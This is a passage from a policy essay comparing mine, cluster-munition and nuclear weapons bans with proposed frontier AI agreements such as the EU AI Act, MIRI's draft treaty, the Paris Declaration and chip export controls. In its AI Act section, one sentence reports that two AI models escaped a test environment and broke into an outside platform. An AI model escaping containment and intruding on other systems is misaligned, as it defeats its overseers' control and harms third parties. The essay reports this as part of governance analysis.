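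Most of this production is unrelated to the exits. The companies that campaigners count as having stopped were in the United States, Türkiye, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. Only South Korea and Israel are among the nine, and in both a known successor took over. No evidence connects production in China, Myanmar, Poland, Romania or Russia to a company that left. North Korea is supplying its own forces and Russia's. *North Korea Tests Missiles with Cluster Munitions* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the country tested five short-range ballistic missiles with cluster warheads in April 2026. Investigators have also found North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine. India's case is less certain because it once bought Textron's bomb and now shows signs of producing its own cluster munitions, but nothing public links the two.

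In the other three countries, the researchers see no signs of recent production. The reason is fairly clear for the United States and Singapore, whose armed forces had stopped ordering, but less is known about Türkiye. The pattern suggests that what followed a company's exit depended on demand from its home government. Another producer took over where the army still wanted the weapon, and elsewhere the exit removed little output that would otherwise have continued. Textron's foreign buyers are the most likely exception. No other maker is known to have taken over its Gulf customers, so they may have lost their supply, though the American suspension had already cut off Saudi Arabia.

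Campaigners can still argue that moving production to new owners is worthwhile. A new maker has to obtain the design, train people and pass the buyer's tests, and a small firm may pay more for parts and loans. No new weapons are made in the meantime, and a government that finds them expensive and late may choose something else. The Army's purchase of BONUS while it waited for the M999 fits this argument, although the Army had planned to buy both from the start.

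In the wars since 2022, new production seems to have mattered little at first. Armies had large stocks left from the Cold War, and when the United States decided to send cluster shells to Ukraine, it took them from its own stores. A political decision had kept those shells out of use, and reversing it did not require reopening a factory. Production matters more as stocks run down, because armies can then use only what somebody is still making. KDI's expansion and the Army's search for American factories suggest that governments are preparing for that.

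Supporters of the American delay seldom consider that it prolonged the military's reliance on old cluster shells, which leave far more submunitions unexploded than the XM1208 would. The Pentagon's 2017 directive let commanders keep using the old shells in the meantime. Elbit's exit contributed to this reliance to whatever extent it delayed the XM1208.

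## When governments want the weapons: nuclear arms, and mines and cluster shells since 2022

Most of the companies that gave up mines or cluster munitions had few orders left, and where an army still wanted the weapon, another producer took over. These cases are a mild test of a treaty's influence. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because the states that own them are spending heavily on them despite a treaty that bans them. A second hard test began in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and several governments that had renounced mines started to want them back.

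### The ban on nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, make, possess or use nuclear weapons. Like the two earlier treaties, it forbids them to help anyone else do so. It took effect in January 2021. More than half of the world's states have signed or joined it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no NATO member has.

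PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) track the money in their *Don't Bank on the Bomb* reports, much as PAX once did for cluster munitions. They count what the larger investors and lenders have put into a company, whatever the company uses it for. Muñoz and Snyder (2026), in *Investing in the Arms Race*, the latest edition, found 301 financial institutions behind 25 companies, up from 260 institutions in the previous edition. The sums, in billions of US dollars, have developed like this:

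| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds held | 461 | 477 | 514 | 709 |
| Loans and underwriting | 286 | 276 | 270 | 300 |

The previous edition had given campaigners better news. Muñoz wrote in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of institutions had dropped by a quarter since the treaty took effect, which implies a starting point of about 350, still more than the current 301. But the value of the shares and bonds rose by 11 percent between 2022 and 2024, so fewer investors had more money in the companies. The 38 percent jump the following year probably came mostly from the rising share prices of arms makers. Two companies new to the list may also account for some of the 41 extra institutions. Snyder of ICAN called the new investment "short term and risky", according to TRT World's *300+ firms accelerate investments in atomic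 weapons as global conflicts multiply*.

Only three of the 301 institutions come from states that have joined the nuclear treaty, and all three are South African. That proves little, because hardly any of the treaty's members have large financial centres.

The number of investor policies against nuclear weapons makers tripled in about a decade, but the companies still had no trouble raising money. There were 35 policies of any kind in 2014, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*. In 2023 PAX counted 109 institutions with a public policy, according to Luxembourg's pension reserve fund, FDC, which is one of the 55 whose policies PAX judged comprehensive. The other policies have gaps like those in policies on cluster munitions, such as exemptions for index funds and for companies that earn only a small part of their revenue from the weapon.

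### Why the contractors stayed

No major contractor appears to have left nuclear weapons work because of the treaty or the reports. The only American company dropped from the latest list is Jacobs Solutions, which helped run the Nevada site where the United States used to test its warheads. Jacobs spun off that business in September 2024, and a new publicly traded company, Amentum, now does the work. Muñoz and Snyder do not credit campaigners with the change.

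The closest case to a company leaving nuclear weapons work under pressure is General Electric's sale of its aerospace division to Martin Marietta in 1993. The American group INFACT had begun a consumer boycott of GE over that work in 1986, and it claimed the sale as a victory. But military budgets were falling after the Cold War, and other conglomerates were selling their arms businesses too. Martin Marietta is now part of Lockheed Martin, which is on the PAX list.

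Six of the 25 nuclear companies offer a more telling comparison. Textron, Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and RTX (formerly Raytheon) all gave up cluster munitions, as did the firms that became part of L3Harris and Northrop Grumman. Each company has the same home government and largely the same shareholders and banks for both weapons, so a general sensitivity to investors can't explain why it dropped one and kept the other. In 2021 Northrop left a small contract to test old cluster munitions, citing human rights, while it was developing the Sentinel, America's next land-based nuclear missile.

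The most obvious difference is money. Nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Honeywell's outstanding nuclear contracts could be worth at least $75 billion, General Dynamics' $28 billion and Northrop's $16 billion. If the $12 billion company from the earlier example sold $1 billion of nuclear work a year at a 10 percent profit, then by Merton's formula about 99.7 percent of investors would have to refuse its shares before the cost to the company matched that profit.

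Foreign customers don't put pressure on nuclear weapons makers either. Hanwha had reason to fear that European defence ministries would hesitate to buy launchers from a maker of cluster rockets, because most European governments had banned those rockets. But nearly all of the same governments rely on American, British or French nuclear weapons for their defence, so they have no reason to shun the companies that build them. The nuclear ban treaty's members buy few arms by comparison.

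Cluster munitions were also easier to replace than nuclear weapons. The US Army could order a rocket warhead full of tungsten fragments, or Sweden's BONUS shell, to do much of the same job. A government that believes in nuclear deterrence sees no substitute for a nuclear warhead. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its nuclear stockpile for the first time since 1992.

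All of these differences depend on the attitude of governments that buy the weapon or rely on it for protection. Investors have been moving towards those governments' position. Muñoz and Snyder report that SEB, a Swedish bank, now accepts nuclear weapons companies with headquarters in NATO countries, and that the German insurer Allianz has opened its sustainability funds to them. PFA, a Danish pension fund that used to exclude all nuclear weapons companies, can now buy shares in Airbus, BAE Systems and Boeing. Many other institutions have kept their restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost ‘Nuclear Exposure’* (2026) describes a survey of fund managers in which 34 percent allowed investment in nuclear weaponry and 38 percent prohibited holdings in companies that make it.

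SEB's new rule is a particular setback for campaigners because stigma depends on people objecting to the weapon itself, whoever makes it. An investor who accepts American warheads but refuses Chinese ones no longer objects to warheads as such.

### American weapons for Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and neither belongs to the convention banning them. In July 2023 the Biden administration began sending Ukraine cluster shells from American stockpiles. These were older and less reliable than Textron's weapons, with a dud rate the Pentagon put at up to 2.35 percent. To send them, the president had to waive the 1 percent limit on the dud rate of exports, which had once given Textron the export market to itself.

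The US decision in November 2024 to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting them (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). It went further than sending cluster shells in one respect, because Ukraine belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty and had promised never to acquire such mines. Campaigners protested against the transfer at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia soon afterwards, as a photograph in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) shows.

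Neither decision required a company to make anything, but the second Trump administration may need new production. Its December 2025 order to stop destroying usable mines delays the need for new ones. But the remaining American mines stop working when their batteries run down, so the Pentagon will eventually need a manufacturer if it wants to keep the option of using mines. It already has a manufacturer for cluster munitions, in Israel, and is looking for others in the United States.

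Diplomacy has shifted in the same direction. The United States abstained on the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster convention for ten years, then voted against it in December 2025.

Private Turkish, American and Bulgarian firms are to handle the planned transfer of American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, so it is better evidence about companies. Whatever made Northrop Grumman withdraw from testing such weapons in 2021 did not stop these firms from agreeing to ship them. Bulgaria is a state party, so the convention obliges it to prevent companies on its territory from transferring cluster munitions or helping others to do so. If Bulgaria lets the Bulgarian firm go ahead, the ban on assistance will look weak even in a case far simpler than a pension fund's shares.

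### The states that left

Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster convention, the first by any member, took effect in March 2025. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, and Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all five gave the invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, so the threat alone doesn't explain the withdrawals. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that Finland left partly because of what Ukrainians had told it about mines and their effect on the fighting. In the 1990s campaigners had persuaded governments that mines were of little military use. Petrova's argument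 that such judgements can change also applies when governments come to see a weapon as more useful.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty. General treaty law allows suspension in some circumstances, but the argument is weak here because members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". Delaying withdrawal until a war ends would also be pointless if a government could suspend its obligations during the war. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports that the Monitor's researchers reject Ukraine's position. Switzerland's government decided in October 2025 to object as well, according to a news item carried by Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

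The Monitor's researchers had found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones appeared to have dropped, though they could not tell how much. Mine Action Review, which publishes a yearly survey of mine clearance, treats Ukrainian use as established and writes of grave breaches, in a summary that Demining EOD Tech reposted as *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025). Russia has used far more mines and has never belonged to the treaty. Any agreement that binds only one side of a war will face this problem, and other members can enforce the treaty only by objecting.

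### Who will make the new mines

Finland wants a million antipersonnel mines for about €100 million. Mikkonen told the news agency STT, in an interview carried by Demokraatti, that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them and that several were willing. Some already produce explosive charges and shells, while others are machining firms with no particular connection to arms. He did not name the companies. In October 2026 the army was still gauging their interest and had signed no contracts. It plans no subsidies to start production.

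The companies would make tripwire mines that soldiers fix to trees, and pressure mines that are laid on or under the ground. Finland gave up both kinds in 2012, and destroyed about a million mines when it joined the treaty. The armed forces had made most of those mines. Joining and then leaving the treaty will therefore have moved the work from the state to private firms, which banks and investors can influence more easily.

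Nammo, a possible bidder, makes artillery ammunition in Finland and is half-owned by the Norwegian state. There is no public sign of whether it is among Mikkonen's half-dozen. If it were, Norway would have to decide whether a company it partly owns may make a weapon Norway has banned. Norway faced almost the same question in 1996 over Dyno Nobel's American subsidiary, which renounced mines within days.

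Poland plans a much larger purchase. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) puts the figure at 14.7 million antipersonnel mines, slightly more than the whole American stockpile of the mid-1990s. The Polish armament agency opened talks with manufacturers in March 2026, the month after Poland's withdrawal took effect. Polish leaders have proposed mining the eastern border if a threat arises, and supplying allies, including Ukraine and the Baltic states, from surplus production.

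At the Finnish price of €100 a mine, Poland's order would be worth nearly €1.5 billion. In the 1990s, world output of conventional mines was worth at most $200 million a year. A pledge cost the 47 American companies almost nothing when Human Rights Watch wrote to them in 1996, but a Polish company that made the same pledge today would give up a great deal of revenue.

Belma, the best-placed bidder, has no such intention. It makes mines in Bydgoszcz and belongs to the state-owned arms group Polska Grupa Zbrojeniowa. Its chief executive, Jarosław Zakrzewski, told GeekWeek in *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* that Belma was the only Polish producer with long experience of mines and had increased its capacity for anti-tank weapons 35-fold. He was glad that Poland had left the treaty. He said most of the other firms that had come forward bought components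 abroad and could not supply the army if the borders closed. He was promoting his own company, but the remark also means that several firms are competing for the work.

Lithuania has said less about its plans. In 2025, Lithuanian and Finnish officials told Reuters that production of anti-personnel mines could start in 2026, to supply both countries and Ukraine (Counter-IED Report, *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*). No Lithuanian manufacturer has been publicly identified since, and Finland's start date has moved to 2028.

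Latvia has also left the Mine Ban Treaty, but the plant its government approved on 13 October 2026 will make anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Valdība apstiprina jaunas prettanku mīnu ražotnes izveidi Latvijā* says much of the output is for export. That may be part of the reason for the choice, because armies bound by the treaty can buy anti-tank mines but not anti-personnel mines.

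There is less evidence on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch lists Poland and Romania among the nine countries with evidence of recent production but names no companies. No manufacturer in the United States has publicly agreed to make the Army's new cluster shell. No company on either side of the Atlantic seems to have publicly refused to make mines or cluster munitions since 2022, the way Motorola did in 1996.

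Banks and funds have had little to refuse so far, because Finland has named no manufacturers and Belma has no listed shares. The loosened policies that Muñoz and Snyder describe concern nuclear weapons. The European Commission still counts antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions as prohibited weapons when it decides what a sustainable fund may hold, so a listed Finnish engineering firm that took a mine contract would lose some shareholders. Judging by the earlier arithmetic, it would probably accept that loss for a contract worth tens of millions of euros. A refusal by its bank or insurer would be more serious, and Nordic banks will have to decide before 2028 whether to refuse such firms.

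Campaigners have shifted their pressure from companies to governments. In 1996 they wrote to individual companies and threatened to publish their names. In October 2026 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wrote to ask the UN secretary-general, European Union officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to press Finland and Poland. According to Perttula, the campaign argues that leaving the treaty does not oblige a country to make mines, so the two governments could still cancel production. Governments are probably the right target, because a state-owned company is the favourite to make the mines in Poland and no firms have been named in Finland.

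### What the treaties still prevent

Defenders of the cluster convention can still say that no member is confirmed to have used the weapons. Human Rights Watch identified Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users in the year to mid-2026, and none of them belongs to the convention. Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions into Israel, and Thailand used them in its border conflict with Cambodia.

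The earlier doubt still applies, since governments that expect to need the weapon may stay out. Lithuania's exit adds to that doubt, because it left when it changed its mind. But it gave notice and waited, as did the five states that left the mine treaty. Leaving openly causes a government some embarrassment and gives others time to object, which secret production would not. These exits also show that the treaty can do little about a member that feels threatened.

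The Mine Ban Treaty has a worse record. There are also allegations that Cambodia, a member like Ukraine, has newly used mines along the Thai border. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published with *Landmine Monitor 2026* on 24 November, links the casualties of 2025 to new use, production and acquisition. The Finnish and Polish plans cannot have contributed to those casualties, because neither country had yet made a mine.

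New members have not made up for the losses. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine treaty in 2025 and Vanuatu joined the cluster convention, but none of the three has an arms industry. Clearance continues, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed in 2025. Finland alone has ordered almost nine times that many mines. Mines in storage hurt nobody, and Finland says it will lay none in peacetime and will record where it lays them in war.

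Members of the cluster convention have also destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions. The United States destroyed more than twice as many without joining, so armies were evidently getting rid of ageing munitions anyway. The members, however, destroyed their entire stocks. When Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023, the United States could send cluster munitions as soon as the president decided to, while Britain, France and Germany, which had once owned large stocks, had none left to send.

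Something similar is delaying the new mines. Demokraatti reports that Finland has to buy them at home partly because few foreign suppliers remain, since most of its partners still belong to the treaty and may not make or sell them. Some countries that have traded arms with Finland never joined the treaty, including the United States, South Korea and Israel. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 and will wait at least two years for its first new mine.

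## What an agreement on frontier AI without the major powers could look like

The mine and cluster munition treaties restrict objects that an expert can take apart. Frontier AI changes every few months, and much of what worries governments happens inside companies before they release anything. An agreement therefore has to specify exactly what it restricts. The main candidates are training that uses more than a certain amount of computing, systems above a certain level of ability, and the use of AI to do AI research.

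### What to restrict

Computing is the easiest of these to measure. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can estimate the total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so applies its strictest duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

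Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would have banned both China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the paper's figures took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations respectively.

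Like the cluster convention's maximum of nine submunitions, such a limit applies whatever a developer claims about safety, but it goes out of date much faster. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take only 10²² a little over four years from now. Developers could then build, without asking anyone, models as capable as those the treaty barely allows today. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

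Nobody can tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it, so the draft relies on monitoring chips. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 hidden chips could reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

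A limit on ability would address governments' fears more directly, such as the fear of a system that can break into computer networks without help. But someone has to build a system before anyone can test it, and the result depends on the test. A developer's results can mislead as badly as the M85 submunition's claimed failure rate did, because users may later draw out abilities that the testers missed. The texts that governments signed in 2026 mention common evaluations and capability thresholds, but none lists tests with pass marks.

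Using AI to do AI research is the hardest activity to define. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build stronger systems with little human involvement. In a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, the government's AI Security Institute reported how far companies had already gone. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. A ban would therefore have to draw a line within an everyday practice, perhaps by allowing AI to write code for a researcher but not to choose the experiments, even though the same software can do both on the company's own computers.

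Scher and colleagues would ban certain research topics and check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The small size of that group will matter less as AI agents take over more of the work.

Only the computing limit is about as precise as the cluster convention's definition, and it would need regular revision to stay useful. MIRI's draft treaty lets a technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless its governing council objects. Members of the cluster convention can change their definition only at an amendment conference. This protects the definition from lobbying, but the same process would be far too slow for AI.

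### What governments and campaigners have written

These are the main texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text and status | Whom it binds | What it restricts | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force since 2024 | Companies that offer models in the EU | Certain harmful uses, and advanced models whose makers don't manage the risks | Companies from any country face fines or loss of the EU market |
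| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since 2024 | States that ratify it | AI activities that violate human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Nothing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, but its signatories want mandatory testing | Other leaders may still sign |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nobody legally | Nothing, but companies promise shutdown mechanisms | Nothing |
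| Manchester Compact, a British proposal for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | No text yet, only four principles | Undecided |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | The United States, China and states that join them | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | Export controls and sanctions, and in the end sabotage |
| Conjecture and ControlAI plan | Middle powers at first | AI research beyond agreed red lines | Trade restrictions, then economic isolation, and in extreme cases force |

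The AI Act is the only one of these with legal force over developers now. The weapons treaties could not bind Textron, but the Act covers a company in California or Hangzhou that offers its model in Europe. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training material, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

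The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and require a company to withdraw a model (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue, 3 percent would be $3 billion.

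The EU's AI Act does not stop anyone from training a model of any size. Its duties apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so a company that keeps a model in-house to speed up its own research largely escapes them. The EU is also short of information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

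In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European companies such as Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and TechInformed reports that the company accused the Commission of "overreach" in the rest of the code.

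Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the AI Act, Euronews (2025) reported. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories when TechInformed examined it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

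The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect once five signatories, including three members of the Council, have ratified it. The United States helped negotiate the treaty and signed it under President Biden. American negotiators resisted firm duties for private companies, and the final text lets each state decide how to deal with those companies. The treaty also leaves out national defence and doesn't limit how powerful a model anyone may build. Its negotiators kept a major power involved and accepted a weaker text, the opposite of what delegates chose in Oslo in 1997.

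In September 2026 a group formed that looks more like the one that met in Oslo. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's, Mark Carney, by text message. Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the resulting statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, evaluation by independent experts, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold.

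The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted the absence of the United States and China. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the leaders published their call, that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that thinks the leaders' statement is too mild. He wants every country to license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement and keep out of its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. Countries could restrict access to their own markets in this way without an agreement with Washington or Beijing.

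The Paris Declaration of 9 November has companies among its signatories, unlike either weapons treaty. Nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it. Google, Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese company. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The AI Act largely leaves out internal use, so this commitment is new, but the declaration has no penalty for companies that break it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

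Britain's Manchester Compact is still only a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
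3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, as did the talks on conventional weapons that failed to ban mines. Any binding agreement would need either American consent or a separate treaty among willing countries.

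### Drafts that would penalise outsiders

The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not oblige its members to punish states that stay out. The draft agreements from AI campaigners are far harsher on such states, because the campaigners believe that a single outsider could endanger everyone.

The United States and China would lead the agreement in MIRI's draft, so it is not a partial-membership agreement. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also aimed at a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

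Still, MIRI has worked out in detail how members should treat states that stay out. Members would sell them no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and would ban imports of their AI services. If an outsider moved towards superintelligence, members would respond first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and then by seizing or disabling hardware. MIRI argues that such an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled chips, factories and access to cloud computing.

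The draft also avoids the dispute over whether a ban on assistance covers investment, because it would forbid members and their citizens to "fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip" or otherwise enable the banned research anywhere. Its rules for leaving are stricter than those of the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires only six months' notice. A state leaving MIRI's treaty would have 12 months to help neutralise its own large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards.

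Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations based in London, have published a plan that starts without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea together easily meet the first condition. But they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia.

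Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on a penalty for crossing each red line, ranging from tighter controls to sanctions to complete economic isolation. Because members would act together, a superpower that retaliated would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group. In extreme cases, dangerous AI research would count under the plan as equivalent to an armed attack, so members could use force in self-defence.

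ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, publicly argued for a ban in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The policy writer Anton Leicht finds the plan honest about what success would take but sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he points out that the plan would mean threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more modest aim for middle powers, keeping enough technology of their own to preserve a choice between the United States and China.

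### What the other powers control

American and Chinese mine factories could get most of what the mine treaty's members made from suppliers elsewhere. Frontier AI, however, depends on chips, and the United States relies on other countries to help make the most advanced ones.

| Holder | What it controls | American influence over it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (ASML) | The only machines that print the most advanced chips | American parts and export licences |
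| Germany (Zeiss) | The mirrors inside those machines | Mostly indirect, through ASML |
| Taiwan (TSMC) | Manufacture of almost all AI processors | Arms supplies, American chip designs |
| South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Most of the fast memory that AI processors need | Military alliance, and the American rival Micron |
| Japan | Chemicals, materials and chipmaking equipment | Military alliance, export cooperation since 2023 |
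| European Union | Access to about 450 million consumers | Threats of tariffs and chip restrictions |
| Norway, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Large state investment funds | The Emirates need American licences for AI chips |

American influence over the chip makers comes partly from law. The United States controls the re-export of certain goods as well as exports from its own territory, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains. A machine that a Dutch company builds with American technology may therefore need a US licence before it goes to China.

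This law lets the United States block a sale, but it can't make a Dutch company sell to an American customer. If the Netherlands refused to supply machines for American chips, Washington would have to retaliate, perhaps by withholding the light source that ASML's subsidiary makes in San Diego. That would stop ASML's production without getting the United States any machines. Taiwan's position is much weaker, because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

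These states have used their control over chips before, but at Washington's request and against China. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking technology to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* says the policy could have backfired over the following years if Dutch and Japanese companies had filled the gap. Both governments agreed to join in January 2023, though some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding". Some people in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and harming Japanese firms with Chinese customers, according to the MIT Center for International Studies.

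Washington has since tried to organise the supply chain more formally through Pax Silica, a US-led group on chips, AI hardware and critical minerals. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia, and BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* describes its expansion to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in January 2026. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticised the group for leaving out Germany and giving Taiwan and the Netherlands only guest status. Germany and the Netherlands, the two European countries with the strongest hold on lithography, were therefore not full members.

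The same two countries have also shown interest in limits on frontier AI. Germany and the Netherlands signed the September call, and the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. South Korea and Taiwan signed neither. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty, because it has no seat at the UN and few governments recognise it as a state. It would have to adopt matching rules of its own.

The EU's power over its market is different because the EU already has a law for using it. But in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. If the Commission excluded an American model, it would have to expect a trade dispute as well as a lawsuit.

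### Investors and frontier AI

State funds can influence AI companies by investing new money in them, which they seldom did with arms makers. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined a funding round for OpenAI in 2024, and Singapore's GIC joined one for Anthropic in 2025. Both Singapore and the Emirates signed the September call, so their governments could make its demands for testing and evaluation a condition of future investments. Norway's fund mostly buys listed shares instead, which gives it votes at companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent.

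The exclusion rules that investors built for mines and cluster munitions don't apply to these companies. No treaty bans frontier AI, and the European Commission's proposed list of prohibited weapons includes only weapons that a treaty expressly bans. Makers of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, fall outside the rules for the same reason. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on these weapons that November, according to a notice from Aguirre's institute. They proposed starting at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a result. Norway's fund still can't add new exclusions.

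Shareholders have more often asked AI companies for information than for restraint. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, more than a third of votes backed a trade union proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's fund supported the proposal, which would not have required Apple to stop or limit anything. Individual funds and banks may have adopted stricter policies on frontier AI or autonomous weapons since then, but nobody appears to keep a regular count of them, as PAX did for cluster munitions. A developer that lost an investor or lender over safety might therefore never appear on a public list.

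## Whether the weapons precedent carries over to frontier AI

Governments that want limits on frontier AI, and doubt that the United States or China will join them, can point to Hanwha and Elbit. Neither company's country had joined the cluster munitions convention, yet both companies gave up the weapons. Getting from there to OpenAI or DeepSeek takes five premises:

1. The weapons bans changed what companies outside the member states did.
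2. Members of a partial agreement on frontier AI would have similar ways to put pressure on outside companies.
3. AI companies would respond to that pressure as the arms makers did.
4. If the companies that responded stopped, the danger would fall.
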